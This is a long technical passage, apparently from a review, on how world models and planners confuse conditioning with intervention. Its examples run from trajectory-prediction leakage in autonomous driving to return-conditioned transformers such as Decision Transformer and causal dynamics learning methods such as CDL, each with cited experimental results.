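| Value of the path from 2 to 4 s | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
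| Value of the path from 4 to 6 s | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |
| Improvement in final position error | 6.47% | 7.46% |
| Improvement in likelihood score | 13.4% | 4.84% |

The first three rows give Shapley values for the final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and true final positions. Shapley values add up to the total benefit, so about 40% of the original model's gain from the robot's path came from motion after the two seconds it was predicting. The values are small on average and vary greatly between cases, probably because most recorded traffic involves little close interaction.

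The test cannot detect leakage within the first segment, such as from the robot's position at two seconds to the forecast for the half-second mark. Masking the third route also halved the value of the first segment, and some of the lost value may have come from such leakage. Results also depend on how the replacement segments are generated, and Tang and colleagues suggest using a transparent planner to produce them for a public benchmark.

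### Why accuracy scores favour the faulty model

The last two rows of the table compare each version with a model that does not receive the robot's path. The two versions have similar position errors, though the masked version's are slightly lower. The likelihood score measures how much probability a model assigned to what happened. The leaking version improves this score by 13.4% and the masked version by only 4.84%, so ranking models by likelihood would favor the faulty one.

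The reason is the same as at the junction. Recordings show only what happened when the car took its actual path, and the leaked information is correct for that path.

Seff and colleagues found the same pattern with their own model. Revealing the other vehicle's path one step at a time raised the accuracy score by 3.7%, while revealing the whole path in advance raised it by 8.2%. They attribute the better score mostly to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks compare accuracy only among models whose Shapley values for later segments fall below a small threshold. Benchmarks still typically evaluate forecasts made without the robot's plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025).

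### Revealing the path step by step

A model can avoid leakage by generating every vehicle's motion in short steps. In *MotionLM*, each step lasts half a second, and each vehicle's next movement depends only on what all the vehicles have done up to that point. To evaluate a plan, the software fixes the robot car's movements and the model generates the other vehicles' movements.

In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) use this method in a planner. After each step, they replace the robot movement that the model generated with the planned one. They call this "exact conditioning", but it matches the second of the two formulas above and is therefore an intervention. Exact conditioning would also give more weight to simulated futures in which the recorded drivers would have been likely to follow the plan. Tang and colleagues had noticed the same use of intervention in place of conditioning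 in older systems, whose designers fixed the robot's actions as an approximation because the exact calculation was too hard.

Seff and colleagues acknowledge that respecting the order of time does not remove hidden confounders. Tolstaya and colleagues show a case in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down together because a traffic light has changed. Suppose a step-by-step model has no information that the light is about to change. If the robot plans to brake in two seconds, the model may infer a red light and predict that the neighbouring car will brake at three seconds. The model passes the Shapley test because the earlier action changes only a later prediction, even though the robot's braking does not affect the neighbouring car. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking whether the model assigns a high probability to the planned path. This check would catch poorly supported paths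 but not ordinary braking.

Poor support can also make a forecast too optimistic. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, two video models, Vista and GEM, received a camera image from half a second before a real crash and the path the car then took. Across 100 scenes, Vista generated the collision in only 9% and GEM in only 12%. In some of the videos, the other vehicle vanished, drove off or kept pace with the car so that the gap never closed. In others, the car left the given path, which is a form of action insensitivity. A model trained partly on accident videos showed a collision in 86% of the scenes.

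Information in the path may have contributed to these failures, along with the lack of crashes in the training data. In uneventful recordings, a driver who keeps going nearly always has a clear road, so a path that continues forward suggests that any obstacle will move. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Leakage in recent systems

Some recent models still allow leakage. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained to predict other vehicles' paths from the robot's future path. The model estimates another driver's present and future intentions and uses each estimate to correct the other, so the robot's later motion can alter the estimate of the driver's present intention. The version of Trajectron++ that receives the robot's plan is also still used, for example as the baseline in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction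 via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026).

A related fault affects the simulators that engineers use to test robot cars. If an engineer instructs one simulated car to cut in late, the car behind should brake only once the manoeuvre becomes visible. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) measured in *CaFe* whether such private instructions affect other cars. They ran each scene twice with the same random numbers, but in the second run they removed the instructions and made the instructed cars repeat exactly the same movements. Any change in how the other cars moved must have come from the instructions themselves.

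When every car had access to the instructions, 82.7% of the nearby moving cars were more than half a metre out of place after eight seconds. Giving each instruction only to its own car reduced this to 26.7%, though cars could still respond to one another's planned but unexecuted movements.

Tung and colleagues built a simulator in which each car receives only forecasts of the others based on their visible motion, which reduced the figure to zero. Its realism score was 0.763, almost the same as those of the two leaking versions, so realism scores would not have revealed the leakage. Removing even these forecasts also prevented leakage, but the cars reacted less well. In targeted tests, the responding car hit the instructed one in 9.8% of runs, compared with 5.8% when it had the forecasts.

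### How planners of 2026 handle the trade-off

According to the review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), planners tend to drive more aggressively when their forecasts depend on the robot's plan, and more passively when they don't. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) attribute the aggression to a leader-follower assumption, in which the robot acts and everyone else adapts. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the formal version, a Stackelberg game, in which the leader chooses its best action assuming that the follower will then choose its own best response. Once the leader has pulled out in front of another driver, that driver's best response is usually to brake, so the leader expects to get the gap.

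Mustafa and colleagues tested several planners in simulated merges from an on-ramp, with other drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Each planner had only 20 runs. Three planners that used the robot's path in their forecasts collided in three to five runs each. A planner that made its forecast before choosing a path collided in two runs and took longer to merge. The researchers' own planner had no collisions.

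All these planners used the same step-by-step prediction model, so leakage from later actions is unlikely to explain the collisions. One of the three assumed that each driver would make the single most likely response, so if that response was to yield, it ignored the chance that the driver would keep going. The researchers' planner samples several responses to each candidate path and penalises the path for its probability of collision. It also favours movements that help reveal another driver's intentions, such as edging forward to see whether the driver yields. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it again had no collisions and got stuck in 5% of runs, against 10% to 30% for the other planners. Two of the three planners criticised as aggressive got stuck more often in these turns than the one that made its forecast first, so the leader-follower assumption doesn't always make a planner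 aggressive.

The benefit of including the robot's path also depends on the traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced their planner's forecasts with ones that did not depend on the car's path. In 30 lane-change scenarios, the overall driving score fell by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, the score barely changed, rising by 0.14.

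Their planner saves computation by predicting reactions to only five basic manoeuvres and then adjusting each path without making a new forecast. A penalty keeps the adjusted path close to the one used to predict other drivers' reactions. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than six points in both sets of scenarios. The optimiser was exploiting predicted reactions to a path that the car would no longer follow.

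Another difficulty arises when the other vehicle is also a robot that makes predictions. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tested several assumptions that two vehicles could make about each other. An optimistic assumption had a small advantage on recordings, where the partner's behaviour was fixed, but the advantage disappeared when both vehicles acted on that assumption. When each vehicle expected its partner to take a contested gap, both held back, and stalls on clockwise routes rose from zero to 0.42 per run. Assuming the worst about the partner made the pair hesitant and reduced their progress.

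## Plans found by conditioning on a good outcome

Most planners propose an action and use the model to predict its outcome. Others take a model of whole trajectories (states, actions and rewards), condition it on a high total reward, and use it to predict the actions that usually accompany that reward. This reduces planning to prediction, but it also credits actions for high rewards that were due to luck.

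Write R for the return, meaning the total reward from the current state s onwards, and π for the behaviour policy. By Bayes' rule, the model chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = π(a | s) P(R | s, a) / Σ_a′ π(a′ | s) P(R | s, a′)

Conditioning on a target return favours actions that are more likely to produce exactly that return, however much they lose the rest of the time. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected return is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4. Only the gamble ever returns 5, so a planner with a target of 5 always gambles, for an expected regret of 1.4. The gamble won in every recording that matches the target, but it still wins only 10% of the time when the planner repeats it.

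This error can occur without a confounder. If the behaviour policy chose at random, the gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 under both the conditional and interventional predictions, and a dynamics model fitted to the data would be correct. The error comes from conditioning on the return, which also conditions on the result of the gamble.

### Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer

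Two models from 2021 made this approach popular, both using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from recent states and actions and the return that followed each. To use it, an engineer enters the desired return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the model as closer to behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded actions, than to methods that estimate an action's value.

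*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Trajectory Transformer turns each trajectory into one long sequence of tokens, sorting continuous quantities into bins. The model plans by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps the best.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which optimism leads both Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer to choose the worse of two actions. The first action earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0, and the second earns 6 or 4, an average of 5. Decision Transformer picks the first action when its target is the highest return in the data, a common choice, because only that action can earn 10. Trajectory Transformer also picks the first action, because its search generates each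 action together with the resulting state and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return. The search therefore selects a favourable response from the environment along with the action.

Lowering the target doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles, one of which returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The behaviour policy chose all three actions equally often, so a third of the trajectories with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A policy that imitates all the trajectories with a return of 1 averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data it has.

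The standard benchmarks of the time largely hid this problem because they had little or no randomness. In a deterministic task, repeating the actions that once earned a return will earn it again. The economics survey cites a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly deterministic dynamics.

### Grouping trajectories independently of chance

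Paster and colleagues worked out which goals a model of this kind can achieve reliably. Suppose the recorded trajectories are sorted into groups by some property, such as their return. A policy that imitates the actions in one group will reproduce that property every time only if knowing the group does not help to predict what the environment does next:

P(next state | history, group) = P(next state | history)

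The history here includes the latest action. Grouping by action passes this test, but grouping by return fails it, because being in the group with a return of 5 reveals that the gamble won.

Their method, ESPER, learns suitable groups in three phases:

1. One network assigns each trajectory to a group, while a second uses the group and the history to predict the next state. Training adjusts the groups to make this prediction worse. Putting every trajectory in the same group would achieve that, so the groups must also help to predict the recorded actions.
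2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from the state and the group's average return, instead of the trajectory's own return.

In the first example, the safe group averages 1 and the gambling group −0.4. The highest available target is then 1, and conditioning on it gives the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent avoided the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the data came from a player that always used that column, so it depended on not being blocked. In a simplified version of 2048, the agent won by making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that keeps its value estimates low where there is little data.

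| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower figure for Decision Transformer in Connect Four, at most 0.2, but ESPER does better with either figure. In the game 2048, using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested return.

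ESPER needs a reasonably good dynamics model, and its training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. It also corrects for luck but not for confounding. At the junction with the hidden countdown, the trajectories in which drivers moved forward average 0.7, so a group of them would still look better than waiting, which earns 0.

### Separating the agent's choices from the environment's

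Villaflor and colleagues' method, SPLT, keeps the search but trains separate models for the policy and the world. Each model receives a short code that stays the same throughout a plan. A policy code may stand for a driving style, such as following closely, and a world code for an event, such as an oncoming car turning across the road. The planner generates a trajectory for every combination of codes, at most 16 × 16 = 256, and chooses the policy code whose worst predicted return is highest. It takes the first action and then plans again.

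The first test of SPLT was a simple simulation in which one car follows another. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away. The following car cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it travels and loses 100 if it crashes.

| Method | Return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
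| Decision Transformer, best recorded controller's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When given the highest return as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. Trajectory Transformer mostly imitated the data because its default search discards unlikely continuations.

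The advantage was smaller in more realistic driving tests in CARLA. On routes through an unfamiliar town, SPLT succeeded in 96.3% of runs, compared with 89% for Trajectory Transformer and 92% for Decision Transformer with the highest target. With a hand-tuned target, Decision Transformer reached 96%, and a method that estimates action values reached 99%. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4 and SPLT 68.5, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But tuning the target requires trial runs, which may be impractical or dangerous outside a simulator.

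### Decision nodes and chance nodes

Choosing by the worst case avoids relying on luck, but it ignores how likely that case is. Add a second gamble to the first example, with the same payoffs but a 90% chance of winning:

| Action | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble that wins 10% of the time | 5 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Gamble that wins 90% of the time | 5 | 4.4 | −1 |

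A search for the best case cannot tell the gambles apart, and a search by the worst case rejects both. Only the average identifies the better gamble. An expectimax search computes it by alternating between decision nodes, for the planner's choices, and chance nodes, for the environment's responses:

value = max_a Σ_c P(c | s, a) V(s, a, c)

Here c is a chance outcome and V is the value of the situation it leads to.

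In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) searched over both actions and learned codes for an action's possible effects. Villaflor and colleagues cite the paper's finding that MuZero played chess drastically worse when it planned as a single player and treated the opponent as an unknown part of the environment.

Stochastic MuZero, which predicts a chance outcome after each move, uses the same alternating tree. Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, explains it with backgammon, where the chance outcome is the next dice roll. The search samples each roll with the probability the model assigns to it, so lucky rolls get no extra weight.

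The model learns the possible outcomes from later observations. It learned 21 outcomes for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one for Go, which involves no chance. At backgammon, it beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg with a much smaller search. The alternating tree is still in use, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a later variant that trains more efficiently.

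### What recent work says about imitating success

Conditioning on outcomes remains common. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that developers use it to fine-tune language models on their own successful answers. Russo proves that it is safe when the definition of success matches the true objective. If each trajectory either succeeds or fails, imitating the successful ones gives

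new π(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q is the probability of success after action a and V is the average probability in that state. This update never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it raises the rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible gain.

For numerical returns, Russo suggests rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the first example, the safe action's return of 1 becomes 1/3, and the gamble's returns of 5 and −1 become 1 and 0, so the gamble succeeds with probability 0.1. If the behaviour policy chose each action half the time, a policy that imitates the successes chooses the safe action with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) = 0.77. This raises the average return from 0.3 to 0.68, whereas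 conditioning on a return of 5 would lower it to −0.4.

Counting only returns above a threshold as successes can work better or worse than this, depending on the threshold. In Russo's example with 100 actions, one action reliably returned about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Moderately high thresholds singled out the good action more sharply, but very high ones favoured the volatile actions and reduced the average return.

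*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating the update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In the same example, the probability of playing safe rises to 0.92 after the second round and 0.97 after the third.

Diffusion models, a newer kind of trajectory model that generates a whole plan by gradually removing noise, can still be too optimistic. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) identifies an "optimism bias" when such a model plans a search for hidden targets.

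### The prize-or-frog problem

A related error involves hidden facts that were settled before the action, whereas the luck in these examples came after it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that show only the choice and the result.

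Let θ be the box with the prize. In the recordings, the choice reveals θ, so P(θ = a | a) = 1 and

P(prize | a) = 1

When the model picks a box itself, without knowing θ, the choice reveals nothing:

P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The spurious action dependence is in the location of the prize, which the model predicts will be in whichever box is opened. The predicted chance of winning is the same for both boxes, so the error gives a planner no reason to prefer the wrong one. The error matters when the planner can do something other than open a box. If the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, opening a box is worth 0 on average, but a planner that uses this model would turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.5 to open one.

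Over several steps, the error can also prevent learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the probability that machine 3 is best becomes

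(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

This is higher than the initial 0.2, even though the machine failed to pay. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. In three demonstration runs of twenty rounds each, the method that treated its choices as evidence kept repeating earlier choices and settled on a wrong machine in two runs. When choices were treated as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine.

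As with the countdown at the junction, the error disappears if the model can observe the hidden fact. It becomes negligible if other observations nearly reveal the fact.

An expert who is available during training can correct the error. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model chooses an action, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, while the model continues from its own. Recordings alone don't allow this. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may contain the model's action, but the hidden fact may have been different in that case.

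### Wrong assumptions about later actions

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a similar error about the agent's own future behaviour, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first choice is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the later choices are. All other sequences lose.

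Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only 1/4 of the time, because they rarely pick two more. Among winning games, the first card is therefore a diamond with probability

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

A model conditioned on winning starts with a heart 2/3 of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win every time. It underestimates the chance of winning after a first diamond because it calculates that chance as if a random player will make the later choices.

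Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this, because a first diamond now always leads to a win. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if it initially gives every action some probability. They also show that training on the model's own actions removes the error in the prize-or-frog problem, since those actions carry no information about the hidden fact.

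Their experiments support the theory only in part. In one, a model learned to open a 15-switch padlock from experts who knew the code. Five digits of the code changed from game to game. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, including failures, reduced the measured error in its predictions of success from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of fine-tuning raised the model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, though the theory guarantees this only in the long run.

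### When an action counts as evidence

Evidential decision theory holds that people should judge an action by what they would expect to happen given that they take it, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) formalizes the difference. An evidential agent uses the conditional prediction, which weights each hidden state s by P(s | a), and a causal agent uses the interventional prediction, which weights it by P(s).

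The best-known argument for the evidential view is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both. A causal agent takes both because the contents are already fixed and the open box always adds $1,000, but agents who take only the closed box tend to end up richer.

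Another example favours the causal view. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection but does not cause it. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten and misses a harmless pleasure. Everitt and colleagues judge the causal and evidential theories by how well the agent fares, and conclude that neither is the final answer.

An evidential planner that acts over several steps can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent treats its whole policy as evidence, its plan not to pet a kitten lowers its estimate of the risk of infection, so it skips the doctor, but if it treats only its next action as evidence, it goes. Traffic models that receive a complete path in advance draw inferences from the whole plan. A causal planner chooses the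 same way in either case, because its choices give it no evidence about the hidden state.

Evidential reasoning is more persuasive when agents resemble one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends it for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. In one example, two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each program gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent defects, while an evidential agent cooperates because its copy will probably make the same choice. The choices of programs built from the same base model could also be correlated, though less strongly.

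This argument does not justify using the conditional prediction at the junction. A planner that cannot see the countdown chooses differently from the recorded drivers, so its action is not evidence about the light, and the probability of green is 0.5 under both theories. The theories could give different answers if the planner met another car running the same software, because the planner's decision would then be evidence of what the other car will do.

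Everitt and colleagues show that causal planning has its own problem, because the planner's decisions can depend on which uncertainties the designer treats as hidden facts and which as later chance events, even when the predicted observations are the same. They know of no general rule for making this choice.

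## Chance correlations in limited data and networks that use every input

In the examples so far, something connected the action to the outcome, such as a countdown the driver could see or a target return that only a lucky gamble could reach. Spurious action dependence can also arise purely by chance.

### Coincidences in small datasets

Suppose a dataset contains 10 transitions for each of two actions, which the behaviour policy chose at random. The state includes 100 exogenous yes-or-no variables, such as whether a distant lamp is on. Each is "yes" at the next step with probability 1/2, independently of the action and of the other variables. One of them might be "yes" after the first action in seven of ten transitions and after the second in only three of ten, a difference of 0.4 in frequency.

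To find how often this happens, add the number of "yes" results after the first action to the number of "no" results after the second. This total behaves like the number of heads in 20 flips of a fair coin. The frequencies differ by at least 0.4 when the total is 6 or less, or 14 or more, so

P(difference ≥ 0.4) = 2 × 60,460 / 2²⁰ = 0.115

About 12 of the 100 variables will therefore seem to depend strongly on the action, though none does. More data quickly reduces this number:

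| Transitions per action | Probability of a difference of at least 0.4 | Expected number among 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.00008 | 0.008 |

Smaller chance differences between actions persist in larger datasets. With n transitions per action, the standard deviation of the difference is 1/√(2n), so halving it takes four times as much data. It is 0.22 for 10 transitions per action, 0.10 for 50 and 0.02 for 1,000.

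Even a small false effect can change a plan. Suppose the planner receives a reward of 1 when the lamp is on, and the first action has a penalty 0.1 larger than the second. A model that learned the frequencies 0.7 and 0.3 predicts that the first action increases expected reward by 0.4 before the penalty, so the planner chooses it. The lamp actually comes on half the time under either action, so the regret is 0.1.

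A large dataset can have the same problem wherever it contains few examples. A million recorded transitions may include only ten in which a car braked hard on a wet bridge.

### Why dense networks keep these links

A dense dynamics model uses every state variable and the action for every prediction, while a sparse model uses only some of these inputs for each prediction. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts the angle of door A partly from door B and the clock, so its prediction can go wrong when the clock shows a time missing from the training data.

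A dense network could learn to give the clock no weight, but training favors using any input that reduces the error on the recorded cases. In the lamp example, predicting 0.7 for one action and 0.3 for the other gives a mean squared error of 0.21 on the training data, while predicting 0.5 for both gives 0.25. On new data, the first pair of predictions does worse, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.25.

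This differs from the junction with the hidden countdown, where the misleading model also scored better on fresh recordings. Testing on new data from the same behaviour policy can reveal that a correlation arose by chance, but not that it comes from a confounder.

### Inputs that move together

Fresh recordings also do not help when two inputs are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a fixed function of the other throughout the data. The network can then predict equally well from either input or any mixture of the two.

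Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, give an example with four variables: time T, position X, speed V and acceleration A, which is the action. Time, position and speed all start at 0. The controller accelerates when the speed is below 1, slows down when it is above 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. If position increases by the current speed at each step, the recordings look like this:

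| T | X | V | Next X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The correct rule is that the next position equals X + V. But the next position also equals T in every row, and a longer recording from the same controller would continue the pattern. Suppose a different controller stops the vehicle at position 5 and leaves it there until time 20. The correct rule predicts a next position of 5, while the rule based on time predicts 20.

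A planner using the second rule would predict that braking has no effect on position, which is action insensitivity. The same ambiguity produces spurious action dependence when the action is one of the collinear inputs. For example, if drivers in the recordings have their headlamps on exactly when it is dark, then current darkness and current headlamp use predict darkness at the next step equally well, and a network may learn that switching off the headlamps brings daylight. This can happen even though the model's inputs include every relevant variable, because the data has no examples of driving in the dark without headlamps or in daylight with them.

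Occasional exceptions to a correlation help a model separate the two variables' effects, but slowly. If it is dark half the time and drivers have their headlamps off in the dark or on in daylight in 1% of cases, the correlation between darkness and headlamps is 0.98. In a linear model, estimating the headlamps' effect then takes about 25 times as much data (1 / (1 − 0.98²)) as it would if drivers used them at random.

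Data from several behaviour policies can also separate collinear inputs. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat each policy as a separate experiment and look for inputs that predict a variable the same way in all of them. Adding recordings from a controller that holds the speed near 2 would eliminate the time-based rule, because position would grow twice as fast. X + V would still fit both sets.

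### Causal Dynamics Learning

Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), tests each input separately and removes those that add nothing to a prediction. The result is a causal graph, with a link from each input to each next-state variable that it directly affects. The method works as follows:

1. For each state variable, train a network to predict its next value. The network first processes each input separately and then combines the results, so it can leave out any input without retraining.
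2. During training, alternate between predictions that use every input and predictions that omit one at random.
3. On transitions held back from training, compare the predictions made with and without each input.
4. Keep the link if the input improves the prediction by more than a threshold, and drop it otherwise. The final model predicts each variable from its remaining inputs only.

For the link from the action to a variable y, the comparison in the third step is

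score = average of log [ P(next y | state, action) / P(next y | state) ]

This estimates the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next value of y when the current state is already known. With perfect probabilities, it is zero if the action adds no information and positive otherwise.

Using held-back transitions matters because a chance correlation can look like a modest real effect on the training data. In the lamp example, the link from the action scores 0.082 on the training data. Its expected score on a large set of new transitions is −0.087, because the learned frequencies predict worse than a constant prediction of 0.5.

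Wang and colleagues prove that a dependence that survives an ideal version of this test is a real causal link if five assumptions hold:

- Variables without a causal connection are statistically independent once their causes are known, and every independence in the data reflects a missing link. Effects that happen to cancel out would violate this.
- The model observes the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.
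- Each variable depends on its own previous value.
- Variables do not affect one another within a single time step. This rules out redundant descriptions, such as listing both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand.
- Given the current state and action, each variable changes independently of the others, which may not hold for the pixels of an image.

Collinear inputs can mislead this test too. In the vehicle recordings, omitting time does not worsen the prediction, because position and speed determine the next position. Omitting speed or position does not worsen it either, because the model can then use time instead. All three inputs score zero, so the test could discard the two real links along with the false one. Yu and colleagues point out that a model with the correct causal graph would not use time to predict position. CDL can find that graph only if the controller sometimes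 departs from its usual speed.

### Where to set the threshold

With limited data, scores are noisy, so a threshold that is too low keeps links that are due to chance, while one that is too high removes real effects. Rare effects are especially likely to be removed because the score is an average over all transitions. Suppose a robot touches a block in 1% of transitions, and knowing the action raises the log-probability of the block's next position by 0.5 in those cases. The average is only 0.005. A threshold of 0.01 would drop this link, and the planner would use a model in which the robot cannot move the block.

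In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot arm, CDL missed real links and kept some false ones. The table held a cube that the arm could move, a fixed cube, a cube that moved at random and three randomly moving markers. The random cube tested whether CDL would attribute its motion to the robot. CDL correctly identified the arm, the gripper and the movable cube as what the action could affect. Of the links it reported, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real links. Most of the links it missed involved the fixed and random cubes, which can block the arm but rarely did. Each training run also kept one or two false links.

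These figures somewhat overstate the performance an engineer could expect on real recordings, because the researchers chose the final threshold by comparing the results with the true graph, which the engineer would not have.

An older approach trains the network with a penalty for each input it uses. In the same experiment, this method found 46% of the real links, and 84% of the links it reported were real. It kept false links that slightly improved its predictions of the constantly moving markers and dropped real links that mattered only occasionally. Yu and colleagues note that there is "no theoretical guarantee that sparsity can lead to sound causality".

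### Results under changed conditions

Dropping false links helps most when conditions change. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated chemistry task with ten coloured objects. Each action recolours one object, which can trigger colour changes in others. The objects' positions have no effect on their colours, so a good model should predict colours equally well wherever the objects are. The training data came from random actions.

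In one version of the task, CDL predicted 97.3% of colours correctly at both familiar and very unfamiliar positions. The accuracy of a model that let each object depend on only one other object fell from 88.0% to 35.7%, so sparsity did not help when the links were wrong. Dense models were about as accurate as CDL at familiar positions, but in some of the harder tasks their accuracy fell by 60% to 90% under changed conditions.

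However, the change of position was extreme. The new positions had a standard deviation of 1,000, while the training positions varied by only a small fraction of 1. When the standard deviation was 100, one of the dense models still did about as well as CDL in the simplest version of the task. In the robot experiment, a much smaller change in the markers' positions made the same type of model fail badly.

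Yu and colleagues extended CDL to tasks with many objects by assuming that objects of the same type follow the same rules. Every object then provides evidence about the same link, which makes coincidences less likely. In a grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters, their method recovered the causal graph perfectly, while four other methods got 90% to 95% of the possible links right.

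They also compared planners that used their sparse model with planners that used a dense version of it. The table shows the average reward over five training runs:

| Task | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, familiar starting states | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Mouse, unfamiliar starting states | 75.1 | 62.2 |
| StarCraft II, collecting minerals | 3.4 | −4.1 |
| StarCraft II, fighting | 266.2 | 269.8 |

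The sparse model's advantage was largest where planning led to unfamiliar states, though results varied considerably between runs. In the fighting task, the planner had to control nine soldiers at once. Yu and colleagues suggest that it could not search the combinations of their actions well enough to reach states very different from the training data.

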